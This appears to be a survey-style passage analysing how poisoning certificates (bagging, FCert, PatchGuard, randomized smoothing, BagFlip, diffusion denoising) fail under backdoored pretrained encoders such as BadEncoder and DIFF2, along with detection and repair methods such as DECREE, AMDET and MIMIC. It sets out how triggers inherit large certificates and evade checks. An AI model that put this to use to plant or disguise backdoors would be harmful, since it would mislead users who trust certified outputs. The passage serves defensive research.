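The certificate proves the left-hand equality if the attacker made at most *k* changes to the fine-tuning data. The middle equality holds under the clean-backbone assumption, which sets *g* equal to *g*<sub>0</sub>. The right-hand equality is ordinary accuracy. A user can estimate it on test images, but no poisoning certificate proves it. A backdoor in the encoder makes the middle equality fail on triggered inputs, while the certificate remains valid.

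### A unanimous vote for the wrong label

Suppose a user divides a set of road-sign photographs into 500 parts and trains a linear head on each part, all on top of the same frozen encoder. The encoder has a backdoor that gives any sign with a small yellow square the features of a priority sign. If someone sticks a yellow square on a stop sign, all 500 heads vote "priority sign".

The attacker has not tampered with any fine-tuning examples, and with a lead of 500 votes, the voting rule gives a certified size of 249, the largest possible for 500 voters.

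With a clean encoder, all 500 heads might have voted "stop", and the rule would have certified that label against 249 changes too. The two certificates don't contradict each other, because each covers changes to the fine-tuning data under a fixed encoder, not a change of encoder.

The certificate also applies to well-intentioned changes. Suppose the user discovers the yellow square, adds 249 photographs of stop signs that carry it, labels them all "stop" and retrains the heads. This new dataset is within 249 changes of the old one, so the certificate guarantees that the original photograph will still receive the label "priority sign".

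The same problem arises when the vote is not unanimous. If the triggered stop sign has the same features as a genuine priority sign, each head gives the two images the same label. For example, if 480 heads label the genuine sign correctly and the other 20 all label it a yield sign, the triggered stop sign gets the same 480 to 20 vote, with a certified size of 229.

Some backdoors affect only part of an ensemble, particularly if each voter adapts the encoder's weights instead of freezing them. Voting cancels such a backdoor if it works on a minority of the voters, but makes it fully effective if it works on a majority. For example, if 300 voters give the attacker's label and 200 give the true one, the ensemble outputs the attacker's label with a certified size of 49. If the numbers are reversed, it outputs the true label with the same certified size.

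This matters most when people use a certificate to decide whether to trust an output. Ghitu and Wicker illustrate their method with an assistant that prepares a money transfer for a financial services worker. The interface colours the details that an attacker could change only by altering many training examples, and it can flag the others for a manual check. If every voter inherited a backdoor from the shared base model, a trigger could make the assistant prepare a transfer to the attacker's account, and the interface could still colour those details as hard to change.

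### The same result with FCert

FCert uses distances instead of votes, but the outcome is similar. In a second constructed example, the user has five support images per class, so each class's score is its median distance from the test image, and the class with the lower score wins. The triggered stop sign lies at distances 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 from the priority signs and 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 and 2.0 from the genuine stop signs. The medians are 0.2 and 1.7, so FCert classifies the stop sign as a priority sign.

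| Support images changed in each class | Highest possible score for "priority sign" | Lowest possible score for "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The wrong label stays well ahead after two changes in each class, so FCert certifies it for a poisoning size of 2, the largest possible with five images per class.

These numbers are invented, but we can work out what to expect from a real attack. BadEncoder is designed to give a triggered image *x* ⊕ *e* the same feature vector as a reference image *r* from the target class. If the two vectors match exactly, every distance that FCert calculates is the same for both images, and so is every vote in an ensemble of heads. The triggered image then gets the same label and certified size as the reference image.

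An approximate match is enough if the reference image has some margin to spare. Let *ε* be the Euclidean distance between the two feature vectors. Replacing *r* with *x* ⊕ *e* changes each distance to a support image by at most *ε*, and so changes each of FCert's bounds by at most *ε*. Using the bounds for *r*, with *y* as the target class, the certificate of size *T* carries over to the triggered image whenever

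$$\overline{R}^y(T) + 2\varepsilon < \min_{c \neq y} \underline{R}^c(T).$$

If the distances in the example were those of a genuine priority sign, its certificate of size 2 would also hold for any image whose features are less than 0.6 away from the sign's.

A user therefore can't expect to screen out triggered images by rejecting predictions with small certificates, because that rule would reject triggered images about as often as genuine images like the reference. A better encoder makes this worse, since the features that give genuine priority signs large certificates also give large certificates to anything the encoder wrongly represents as a priority sign.

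### Agreement without correctness

Researchers have shown that a certified label can be stable but wrong for another kind of certificate, which covers small changes to the test image instead of changes to the training data. This kind of certificate guarantees that no change smaller than a given radius would alter the label.

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) changed images by more than the certified radius but kept them natural-looking, mainly through smooth shifts in brightness. Their attack searches for an altered image whose surrounding images all get the same wrong label. In one case, the altered photograph had a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original.

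On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger average radii than natural ones at all four noise settings (0.65 compared with 0.47 at one of them). On ImageNet, they had larger radii at only one of three settings, and the difference was small. Ghiasi and colleagues note that these certificates are still technically correct, but warn against treating them as evidence that a label is right. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) likewise argues that certificates can't be used to distinguish clean inputs from adversarial ones, and that presenting them as protection can give users a false sense of security.

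Ghiasi and colleagues' attack and encoder poisoning both involve a change that the certificate doesn't cover. Ghiasi and colleagues had to make a separate change for each image, but an attacker can poison an encoder once and then use the trigger on many images.

Ghitu and Wicker's results also show that a large certificate can have little to do with the quality of an answer. When they certified generated text in blocks of five tokens, later blocks had larger certificates than earlier ones because the models tended to fall back on stock sentences, such as a polite refusal, so more of them agreed.

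Their validity certificates come closer to what a user wants. They count the changes an attacker would need to produce a particular output from the user's list of unwanted outputs. If a backdoor has already produced that output, the count is zero, so the method doesn't certify it as safe. But the user could have caught the output just by checking it against the list.

For many tasks, nobody can list the harmful outputs in advance, because the right answer depends on the request. The user could instead treat every output other than the ensemble's own as harmful. But if the poisoned encoder makes the ensemble produce the attacker's output, that output counts as safe and can get a large certificate.

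### Why certified accuracy doesn't reveal a backdoor

Zhang and colleagues consider a backdoor successful if the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs stays above one threshold and the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label exceeds another. Researchers normally calculate certified accuracy on ordinary test images, so it relates only to the first condition, which a competent attacker has already met.

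In FCert, the certified poisoning size for a test image depends on the encoder only through the feature vectors of that image and the support images. If a poisoned encoder gives the test and support images the same feature vectors as a clean encoder, its certified accuracy is the same at every poisoning size, regardless of how it handles triggered images.

BadEncoder doesn't achieve this exactly, but its utility term trains the encoder toward it. When Jia and colleagues attacked CLIP, the STL10 classifier built on it lost only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on clean images.

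Jia and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy but not certified poisoning sizes. The sizes could shift even if accuracy doesn't, because they depend on how clear each prediction is. But to notice a shift, the user would need to run the same test on a clean copy of the encoder, and anyone who had a clean copy could use it instead of the poisoned one.

Adding triggered images to the test set would expose the backdoor, but the user would have to know the trigger. Even if the user knew it was a 10 × 10 pixel square in the bottom right corner, there would be about 10<sup>722</sup> possible colourings to try. Some methods for checking encoders therefore try to reconstruct the trigger instead of guessing it.

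Passing every test on ordinary inputs can't, in general, rule out a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how a dishonest company that trains models for others could build a classifier that customers can't distinguish from a robust one, although a slight change to any input can alter its label. This theoretical result covers particular constructions, not the contrastive encoders discussed here, and at least one attack on those, BadEncoder, leaves traces in the feature space.

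### How many inputs can the attacker affect?

Wang and colleagues reply that targeted poisoning affects too few inputs to change an average much, and we can quantify this. If FCert's certified accuracy is *a* with a clean encoder, and poisoning the encoder makes the classifier wrong or uncertified on a share *q* of the inputs, the classifier is still correct and certified on at least *a* − *q* of them.

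For targeted poisoning, *q* is usually tiny, and the reply holds. With a backdoor, *q* is the share of inputs to which someone adds the trigger, and the attacker can choose it long after the encoder has been trained. If certified accuracy is 90% on clean images and 5% of the images in use carry a working trigger, the guaranteed share falls to 85%. If the classifier filters uploaded pictures, an attacker can put the trigger on every picture they upload, and the bound then guarantees nothing for those pictures, however high the average is for everyone else.

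Certified accuracy remains a valid lower bound on accuracy for clean images that the encoder handles normally, but the bound does not apply when an attacker can add triggers to the inputs.

### Why the budget can't include pretraining data

The certificate covers up to 249 changes to the fine-tuning data, but none to the pretraining data. The voting proof relies on each changed fine-tuning example affecting only one voter. All the voters share the encoder, so a single change to the pretraining data could affect all of them.

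Let *P* be the pretraining data and *A* the pretraining procedure, so that *g* = *A*(*P*). If the attacker leaves *P* alone and makes *k* changes to *D*, at most *k* of the *S* votes can change. If the attacker changes even one example in *P*, the encoder may change and every head may receive different features. The proof then has to allow for *S* corrupted votes, which would require

$$V_1 - V_2 \geq 2S + 1.$$

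The lead can't exceed *S*, so this condition never holds. The proof can't cover any pretraining changes, even when the vote is unanimous.

FCert's proof fails at the same point, since a new encoder can change every distance and not just the distances to a few altered support images. It could be rescued by a limit on how far the features move. If no relevant feature vector moves by more than *δ*, each Euclidean distance changes by at most 2*δ*, and the prediction is safe whenever

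$$\overline{R}^y(T) + 4\delta < \min_{c \neq y} \underline{R}^c(T).$$

But someone would have to prove a value of *δ* for the entire pretraining run, and FCert's analysis offers no way to do that.

Zero is the limit of what these proofs can guarantee. It doesn't mean that changing one of CLIP's 400 million training examples would flip the label of a typical image. But in some of Carlini and Terzis's models, three poisoned pairs were enough to change the label of a chosen picture. Leaving aside random variation between training runs, a correct pretraining certificate for those cases could cover at most two poisoned pairs.

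In Levine and Feizi's experiments, sharing an encoder gave a larger certificate against a narrower kind of poisoning. With 1,000 voters on shared SimCLR features, their CIFAR-10 classifier was 89.02% accurate and had a median certificate of 392 flipped labels, which covers only changes to labels. When the voters were trained from scratch, the median certificate was only nine, but it covers inserted and deleted images.

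### What the guarantee is still good for

The certificates are still useful because they are valid against an attacker who can change only the fine-tuning data, and such attackers are realistic. Suppose someone wants to sabotage a company's classifier, which runs on an encoder published two years ago. They can't change the published file, but they may be able to slip bad examples into the labelled data the company is now collecting.

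FCert's guarantee holds even if this attacker knows every weight in the encoder, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers who poison a fine-tuning dataset don't know the encoder's architecture.

The certificate's usefulness depends on whether the fine-tuning data or the pretraining data is easier to poison. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may be unable to poison a small support set from a trusted source. For example, a user with five classes and five images of each could take all 25 photographs personally. Nobody can personally check a pretraining set of 400 million image-caption pairs, so in such a case the certificate covers the smaller risk, a poisoned support set, and relies on the assumption that the backbone is clean to rule out the larger one.

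The certificate also has some value when the encoder is poisoned. Zhang and colleagues describe a case where one attacker poisons the encoder and another, unaware of the first, poisons the fine-tuning data with a different trigger. A certificate calculated with the poisoned encoder still limits what the second attacker can do, including on inputs the first attacker's backdoor doesn't affect.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that one attacker could control both the encoder and the fine-tuning data if a user gets them from the same dishonest supplier. Suppose the encoder's backdoor makes 240 of 500 voters choose the attacker's label on a triggered image, while the other 260 still give the true label. The certified size for that image is only 9, because ten changes to the fine-tuning data could produce a tie. This figure is correct, but the user would see it only by certifying that particular image,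 and the same ensemble could have certificates near 249 on clean images.

A certificate for the head can also form part of a longer proof, if someone can prove the middle equality in the chain without relying on trust. The user can calculate a certificate with their encoder *g* and dataset *D*, and this certificate links *D* to the unknown clean dataset *D*<sub>0</sub>. The rest of the proof must then show that *g* and the clean encoder *g*<sub>0</sub> give the same label with heads trained on *D*<sub>0</sub>. Since the user doesn't know *D*<sub>0</sub>, this has to hold for every dataset within *k* changes of *D*. Showing it only for heads trained on *D* wouldn't be enough, because the user would then need a certificate calculated with *g*<sub>0</sub>, which they may not have.

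Most security proofs rest on assumptions like this. Levine and Feizi's theorem also needs deterministic training, which the user can enforce, but the user usually has no way to ensure that the backbone is clean. We should therefore read a certified size of 249 as a claim about one fine-tuning dataset and one encoder file, assuming the file is clean.

### Has anyone measured this?

No published experiment appears to have calculated fine-tuning certificates on a deliberately poisoned encoder, so the conclusions above about certified labels and sizes are inferences from the proofs and from how attacks such as BadEncoder move features.

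A simple experiment would be to poison CLIP with BadEncoder, build FCert or a bagged ensemble on top, and compare the certified sizes of triggered images with those of genuine images from the target class. If the inheritance argument is right, the sizes should be similar whenever the attack works. If triggered images had much smaller certificates, rejecting low-certificate predictions would offer more protection than the argument implies. Attacks such as DRUPE, which spread triggered images across the target class's region, would be a useful second test because some of those images may lie close to a boundary.

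The closest experiments concern certificates for small changes to test images. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) planted a backdoor in a classifier for handwritten digits so that a trigger would stop the system from certifying its predictions. On clean data, the reference figures were 97.8% accuracy and 90.8% certified robustness. On triggered data, accuracy was 63.6% and certified robustness was 38.0%, even after the researchers tried to repair the network by removing 96 of its least active neurons.

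This supports the view that good certificates on clean images don't rule out a backdoor. But this attack made certificates disappear, whereas the one in the road-sign example attached them to the wrong label. A user would at least notice that the system had stopped certifying those inputs.

*How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) also describes an attack that poisons the victim's own training data so that images of a chosen class end up with smaller certified radii. The attack works even when the victim uses training methods designed to make the radii large. It doesn't involve a pretrained encoder.

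Jia and colleagues tested one certified defence, PatchGuard, on classifiers built on a poisoned encoder. PatchGuard certifies predictions against a patch placed on the test image, so unlike a fine-tuning certificate, it at least addresses the trigger. Its certified accuracy was still zero on all three datasets they tried.

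## Do certificates against altered test inputs close the gap?

A backdoor in an encoder does nothing until someone adds the trigger to an image. Some certificates address that step. They prove that a classifier gives an image *x* the same label after any change from an allowed set, such as every square patch up to a certain size. If *F* is the finished classifier and *T*(*x*) contains all the allowed versions of *x*, the certificate states

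$$F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in T(x).$$

Here *F* includes the encoder as the user downloaded it, so the proof doesn't need the clean-backbone assumption. If *x* has a certificate and the allowed changes include the trigger, adding the trigger to *x* can't change the label *F* predicts, however the backdoor got into the encoder.

The argument also works when the user sees only the triggered image, provided the allowed changes include restoring the original pixels. A certificate for that image then proves that the clean image would get the same label. So if a trigger from the allowed set changes the label, neither image can have a certificate. A fine-tuning certificate doesn't offer this protection, because it can give the attacker's label a large certified size.

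Certificates against altered test inputs can't help against targeted poisoning, where nobody alters the test image. The poisoned encoder maps the original image to the wrong place in feature space, so *F*(*x*) is already wrong. Against backdoors, these certificates help only if the set of alterations they cover includes the trigger.

### How PatchGuard limits a patch

In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) developed a certificate against one patch of limited size, placed anywhere on the image. They had observed that a patch covering 3% of the pixels could make ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, misclassify 95.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.9% of ImageNet images. They found two reasons. Each local feature in ResNet-50 depends on a region of 483 × 483 pixels, larger than the usual 224 × 224 image, so a small patch can affect most of the features. The network then averages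 the features, which lets a few extreme values dominate.

PatchGuard uses networks in which each feature sees only a small part of the image, called its receptive field. In one version this is a 17 × 17 square, and in another it is a narrow strip. If the patch is *p* pixels wide, the receptive field *r* pixels wide and neighbouring fields *s* pixels apart, the patch can touch at most

$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

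features in that direction. Each feature contributes some evidence, never negative, for each class. PatchGuard finds the window of *w* features with the most evidence for a class, deletes it and adds up the rest. It repeats this for every class and picks the one with the highest remaining total.

Let *W* be the window of features that the patch touches, *t<sub>c</sub>* the evidence for a wrong class *c* outside *W*, and *e* the evidence for *c* that the attacker creates inside it. PatchGuard deletes the window with the most evidence for *c*, so the deleted evidence *e*′ is at least *e*, and the class's total is *t<sub>c</sub>* + *e* − *e*′ ≤ *t<sub>c</sub>*. The attacker therefore can't raise that total above what the untouched part of the image supports.

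The attacker can also erase the true class's evidence inside *W*. PatchGuard then deletes the strongest remaining window for that class as well. If that window holds evidence *m<sub>y</sub>*, the prediction *y* is safe whenever

$$t_c < t_y - m_y$$

for every wrong class *c* and every possible position of *W*. On CIFAR-10, the version with strips had an ordinary accuracy of about 84.5%. It certified correct predictions for 57.7% of images against 5 × 5 patches and 41.8% against 8 × 8 patches.

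### The test against BadEncoder

Jia and colleagues applied the version with strips to classifiers built on their poisoned CIFAR-10 encoder. The trigger was a 10 × 10 square that covered 9.8% of the 32 × 32 image.

| Task | Attack success without PatchGuard | Attack success with PatchGuard | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 98.64 | 56.34 | 0 |
| House numbers | 99.14 | 59.89 | 0 |
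| STL10 | 99.73 | 46.46 | 0 |

PatchGuard weakened the attack but certified nothing, so Jia and colleagues concluded that it was insufficient. They suspect its lower bound on accuracy is loose. PatchGuard allows for a different worst-case patch on every image, whereas a backdoor uses the same trigger each time.

A tighter bound might have certified some of the triggered images, since the classifier kept at least 40% of them out of the target class and none had a certificate. But it wouldn't have solved the problem, because certified accuracy can't exceed the classifier's accuracy under the actual trigger, and the classifier still assigned about half of the triggered images to the target class.

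The size of the trigger also matters. On CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues used strips that are four pixels wide and start one pixel apart, so a 10-pixel patch touches 13 of about 30 strips. The true class can lose those 13 and then 13 more to masking, which leaves only a few strips to outweigh the evidence for every other class. Trigger size probably isn't the whole explanation, because Xiang and colleagues still certified 41.8% of images against an 8-pixel patch, which touches 11 strips.

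Another possible cause is that an encoder pretrained on ordinary crops extracts little information from narrow strips. Jia and colleagues don't report PatchGuard results for a clean encoder, so we can't tell how much of the failure the backdoor caused.

### Randomized smoothing

Other certificates limit the total size of a change instead of its location. The best-known method is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, applied to ImageNet. Given any classifier *f*, the smoothed classifier *g* adds random noise to the image many times and returns the most common label:

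$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

If *f* gives the leading label with probability *p<sub>A</sub>* and the runner-up with probability *p<sub>B</sub>*, the label of *g* stays the same for every change of Euclidean length less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With *σ* = 0.5, *p<sub>A</sub>* = 0.99 and *p<sub>B</sub>* = 0.01, the radius is about 1.16. A small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority. As with bagging, the user estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the certificate holds only at a chosen confidence level.

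The theorem assumes nothing about *f*, as Cohen and colleagues emphasise, so it is just as valid when *f* contains a poisoned encoder. The radius describes how far someone must alter this image to change the label this model gives it. It doesn't measure how far the encoder is from a clean one, or how many pretraining examples an attacker changed.

Whether a trigger falls inside the radius depends on its length. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a trigger that changes *n* values by *d* each has length *d*√*n*. Some examples, counting three colour values per pixel:

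| Change | Length |
|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1.7 |
| A 10 × 10 white square over mid-grey | 8.7 |
| A 50 × 50 white square over mid-grey | 43 |
| Every value in a 224 × 224 image shifted by 1/255 | 1.5 |

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. BadEncoder's default triggers, the two white squares in the table, are usually far outside these radii. Even an invisible trigger can fall outside them, because tiny changes spread over a large image add up. But a white square on a corner that is already almost white may change the image by less than 0.5, and a certificate at that radius would then prove that the square doesn't change that image's predicted class.

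If a short trigger still worked under the noise, the clean images it affects would have radii no larger than the trigger's length, and those small radii would be evidence of the trigger. A long trigger can work without reducing the radii of clean images, and triggered images can have their own radii within which the prediction stays the attacker's label.

### Certificates for training data and test inputs together

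Some certificates allow the attacker to alter both the training data and the test image. Let *h*(*D*, *x*) again be the label that a classifier trained on *D* gives to *x*. The guarantee is

$$h(D', x') = h(D, x) \quad \text{for every } D' \in B_k(D) \text{ and } x' \in T(x).$$

*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) treats training and prediction as one function and adds noise to its inputs, including the training set. *RAB* (2020) also extends smoothing from test images to trained classifiers.

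*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combined this idea with bagging. It trains many models (1,000 in the experiments), each on its own sample of the training data, and has them vote. It also randomly changes some features of the sampled examples and of the test image, which can disrupt the trigger.

The main backdoor tests let the attacker change only one feature, such as a pixel value, in each poisoned example and in the test image, whereas BadEncoder's small square changes up to 300 values. On two classes of CIFAR-10, BagFlip had an ordinary accuracy of 71.7% and a certified accuracy of 29.2% when the attacker could poison 0.2% of the training examples. RAB certified nothing on the same task, even with no poisoned examples. On all ten classes, Zhang and colleagues report that BagFlip's certified sizes against backdoors were almost zero.

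If the user trains heads on a downloaded encoder, *D* again contains only the labelled images, so changes to the pretraining data do not count toward *k*.

Like TextGuard, BagFlip can protect against a poisoned encoder only through its limit on changes to the test input. Its proof would cover an encoder trigger that altered only one feature, even though the backdoor came from outside *D*. It wouldn't cover larger triggers or targeted poisoning of the pretraining data.

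### Pretrained denoisers need the same trust

Smoothing needs a classifier that works on noisy images, and most don't. A common solution is to clean up each noisy copy with a diffusion model, as LeFCert-LD does. Training a diffusion model is expensive, so users often download one and have to trust its supplier as well as the encoder's.

*Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) uses a diffusion model to clean the training data instead. Clean-label poisoning leaves every label correct, as feature-collision attacks do. The defence adds noise to the whole training set, removes it with an off-the-shelf diffusion model and trains a classifier on the result. To get a certificate, the user repeats this many times and takes a vote among the classifiers. The certified radius now bounds the total change to the training images. Hong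 and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers for this, at about 15 seconds each.

In practice, a single round of denoising was often enough to stop an attack. One attack on a fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifier succeeded in all 100 trials without the defence and in none with light denoising, while accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. On the harder Tiny ImageNet, the same attack still succeeded every time with light denoising, and stopping it required more noise. The certificates guarantee much less protection than these results suggest. Hong and colleagues note that attacks failed even at levels of input change for which they could certify nothing.

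The certificate covers targeted poisoning but not backdoors, because it assumes that nobody alters the test image. It also treats the diffusion model as fixed. The threat model includes only changes to the training data, so the user has to assume that the diffusion model is clean. If someone has tampered with it, the proof stays valid, as it does with a shared encoder, but every voter trains on images that the tampered model has processed. Hong and colleagues also improved accuracy in many cases by starting from a classifier pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a second network that the certificate treats as fixed.

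No experiment appears to have tested this defence with a backdoored denoiser. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) provides the nearest evidence, by backdooring diffusion models that clean test images. The attack, DIFF2, blends a faint pattern across the whole image. The backdoored model cleans ordinary images normally but preserves the pattern, which then misleads the classifier. The attacker can design the pattern on a substitute classifier, without access to the user's.

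Li and colleagues measured certified accuracy on 500 test images per dataset, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives percentages.

| Dataset and radius | Clean images, clean denoiser | Clean images, backdoored denoiser | Triggered images, clean denoiser | Triggered images, backdoored denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 61.4 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 8.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 48.3 | 44.2 | 46.7 | 17.4 |
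| CIFAR-100, 0.5 | 28.8 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 1.0 | 17.3 | 15.4 | 16.6 | 4.7 |

On clean images, the backdoored denoiser lost between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points, which a user might not notice without a clean denoiser for comparison. On triggered CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell by 51.1 points. Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, so it doesn't show how many of the lost images were certified for a wrong label and how many had no certificate.

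With the backdoored denoiser, certified accuracy on triggered images is higher at radius 1.0 than at 0.5. A single smoothed classifier can't produce this result, because any label certified at 1.0 is also certified at 0.5. The rows may therefore come from different noise settings, although the paper gives only one. Li and colleagues suggest instead that larger perturbations disrupt the trigger. The drop in certified accuracy is large at both radii, so the main finding doesn't depend on this discrepancy.

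An attacker may be able to compromise the denoiser by poisoning its fine-tuning data, without editing its weights. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a clean diffusion model on partly poisoned data and used it to clean test images before classification. They did not calculate certificates for this test. With 0.3% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the classifier mislabelled 41.5% of triggered images, and with 2% it mislabelled 79.1%. The error rate with a clean diffusion model was 11.6%.

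They also propose a check for backdoored denoisers. The user adds heavy noise to ordinary images, lets the diffusion model reconstruct them, and runs the classifier on the reconstructions. If the diffusion model tends to reconstruct triggered images, the classifier's labels cluster on a few classes. In a test on ten clean and ten backdoored models, the check worked best when the attacker had a particular target label. The results for clean and backdoored models overlapped much more for attacks that aim only to cause errors, the kind Li and colleagues used against the certificates.

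## Can an encoder be checked or cleaned before use?

If users could test whether an encoder is clean, they wouldn't have to take the clean-backbone assumption on trust. Researchers have proposed many ways to find or remove a backdoor in an encoder. Which methods a user can apply depends on whether they have the pretraining data, the weights or only the feature vectors the encoder returns. Almost all the methods also need a smaller clean dataset or a different clean model, which the user then has to trust instead.

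### Filtering the pretraining data

Developers can try to filter out the poisoned pictures that hashes miss. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) look at how crowded the feature space is around each training example. An ordinary photograph of a dog has many close neighbours because a web dataset contains thousands of similar photographs. Poisoned examples have much sparser neighbourhoods, so a filter can look for unusually isolated examples. They also reported a naturally occurring backdoor in a public dataset and in a public model, so an encoder can have a backdoor even if nobody attacked it.

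Other methods leave the poisoned pairs in the dataset and change the training. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two. RoCLIP randomly re-pairs images and captions during training, which makes the model less likely to learn a false pair. SAFECLIP sorts the pairs into a safe set and a risky set and trains on each with a different loss.

All three methods require the pretraining data, and the last two also require control of the training run. Someone who downloads a finished encoder usually has neither, so they would have to trust that the developer filtered the data. Filtering also doesn't prevent an attacker from editing the weights afterwards. An attacker who knows about the density filter could try to make the poisoned examples less isolated, for instance by giving them features similar to those of real pictures from the target class.

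### Searching the weights for a trigger

A user who has the weights can try to reconstruct the trigger, which is called trigger inversion. For an ordinary classifier, the user starts with a random patch and adjusts it by gradient descent until it makes the classifier give many different images the same label. An encoder doesn't output labels, so DECREE, introduced in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao et al., 2023), looks for a patch that makes the encoder give different images similar features.

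This search suits BadEncoder, whose triggered images cluster tightly. It should find less with DRUPE, which spreads them out.

DECREE works on image encoders, while AMDET, the method in *Assimilation Matters*, does a similar search on text encoders such as the one in CLIP. A text encoder produces one vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and in a clean encoder these vectors differ from each other. When the input to a backdoored encoder contains the trigger, most of the other tokens' attention goes to the trigger, so their vectors become alike, with an average similarity of about 0.8. Wang and colleagues call this feature assimilation.

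Text is awkward to search because words are discrete, and there is no small step from one word to the next. AMDET therefore searches for a vector *v* that it can insert at the start of a prompt, whether or not any real word corresponds to it. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -A(v) + \lambda\, B(v) + \gamma\, C(v)$$

over about 4,000 ordinary prompts. *A* is the similarity between the token vectors within each prompt. *B* is the similarity between the encoder's output with *v* and without it. *C* is the similarity between the suspect encoder's output and that of an anchor model, such as the official CLIP, when both receive *v*. A low loss means that *v* overrides the rest of the prompt in the suspect encoder but has a different effect in the anchor.

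AMDET depends heavily on an anchor that the user has to assume is clean. When Wang and colleagues removed the anchor term, the method detected none of the backdoored models.

Wang and colleagues also found such vectors in encoders that nobody had attacked, including OpenAI's official CLIP. Inserting one makes the encoder ignore the rest of the prompt. They compare these natural backdoor features to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes that cause a model to make errors on almost any input. Finding a vector that works like a trigger therefore doesn't prove that someone planted it. AMDET is meant to separate the two cases by measuring how the loss changes around *v*. The loss surface tends to be smooth and bowl-shaped around planted backdoors but irregular around natural ones.

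In tests on 1,800 backdoored encoders and 1,800 clean ones, AMDET detected 88.89% of the backdoored encoders on average, and 91.87% of the encoders it flagged were backdoored. Each check took between five and six minutes on one graphics card. Wang and colleagues then trained encoders with a penalty on feature assimilation, to imitate an attacker who knows that AMDET uses it to detect backdoors. The backdoors still worked at least 97.5% of the time, and AMDET still detected at least 96% of them. This attacker didn't try to disguise the shape of the loss surface, which AMDET also checks.

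Half of the encoders in these tests had backdoors, presumably a far higher share than on a model-sharing site. For the standard CLIP model with a text target, AMDET caught 91.67% of backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged about 13% of clean ones. If one encoder in 100 had such a backdoor, an encoder that passed the check would still have about a one in 1,000 chance of being backdoored, and only about one in 15 flagged encoders would be backdoored.

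That usefully reduces the risk, but only from the kind of backdoor Wang and colleagues tested, in which a fixed text trigger works on any prompt. Someone using a classifier built on CLIP's image encoder would need a check like DECREE instead.

### Repairing the weights

Instead of deciding whether an encoder has a backdoor, a user can treat every encoder as suspect and try to clean it.

The simplest way to clean an encoder is to fine-tune it on clean data. CleanCLIP (2023) continues CLIP's contrastive training on clean image-caption pairs to weaken the link between the trigger and the target. CleanerCLIP (2024) adds altered captions to this training, and repulsive visual prompt tuning (2025) instead trains a small set of added prompt vectors. All three methods need clean data, and a strong attack such as BadCLIP++ can survive clean fine-tuning.

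Mudjacking (2024) patches an encoder after deployment by adjusting its weights to remove a backdoor. It starts from a triggered input that the backdoor caused the classifier to get wrong, so someone has to notice the attack first.

MIMIC, described in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024), avoids the poisoned weights by training a new encoder. It uses distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network, here the suspect encoder. The student has the same architecture but starts from random weights and learns from 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the pretraining data. Because the trigger never appears in these images, the student should see only the teacher's normal behaviour.

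Distilling a backdoored encoder into a new student model doesn't always remove the backdoor. When the student learned only to reproduce the teacher's features, alongside ordinary contrastive training, the attack still succeeded 69.04% of the time, even though the student had never seen the trigger. Han and colleagues conclude that copying all of the teacher's features also copies the backdoor.

MIMIC therefore adds a loss that trains the student to attend to the same image regions as the teacher at each layer. The loss gives more weight to layers that share more information with the final features, because Han and colleagues expect those layers to hold most of the useful knowledge.

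They compared MIMIC with seven other methods, giving each the same 2,000 clean images. The table shows average percentages over six combinations of pretraining dataset and task for encoders poisoned with BadEncoder.

| Repair method | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.30 | 97.67 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.17 | 17.54 |
| Unlearning a trigger found by DECREE | 68.71 | 78.10 |
| MEDIC (an earlier distillation method) | 65.79 | 13.95 |
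| MIMIC | 76.77 | 8.14 |

The result for DECREE shows that a reconstructed trigger can be close enough to the real one to reveal a backdoor but too inaccurate to remove it. For MIMIC, some of the remaining 8% isn't due to the backdoor, because a clean classifier also misclassifies some triggered images as the target class.

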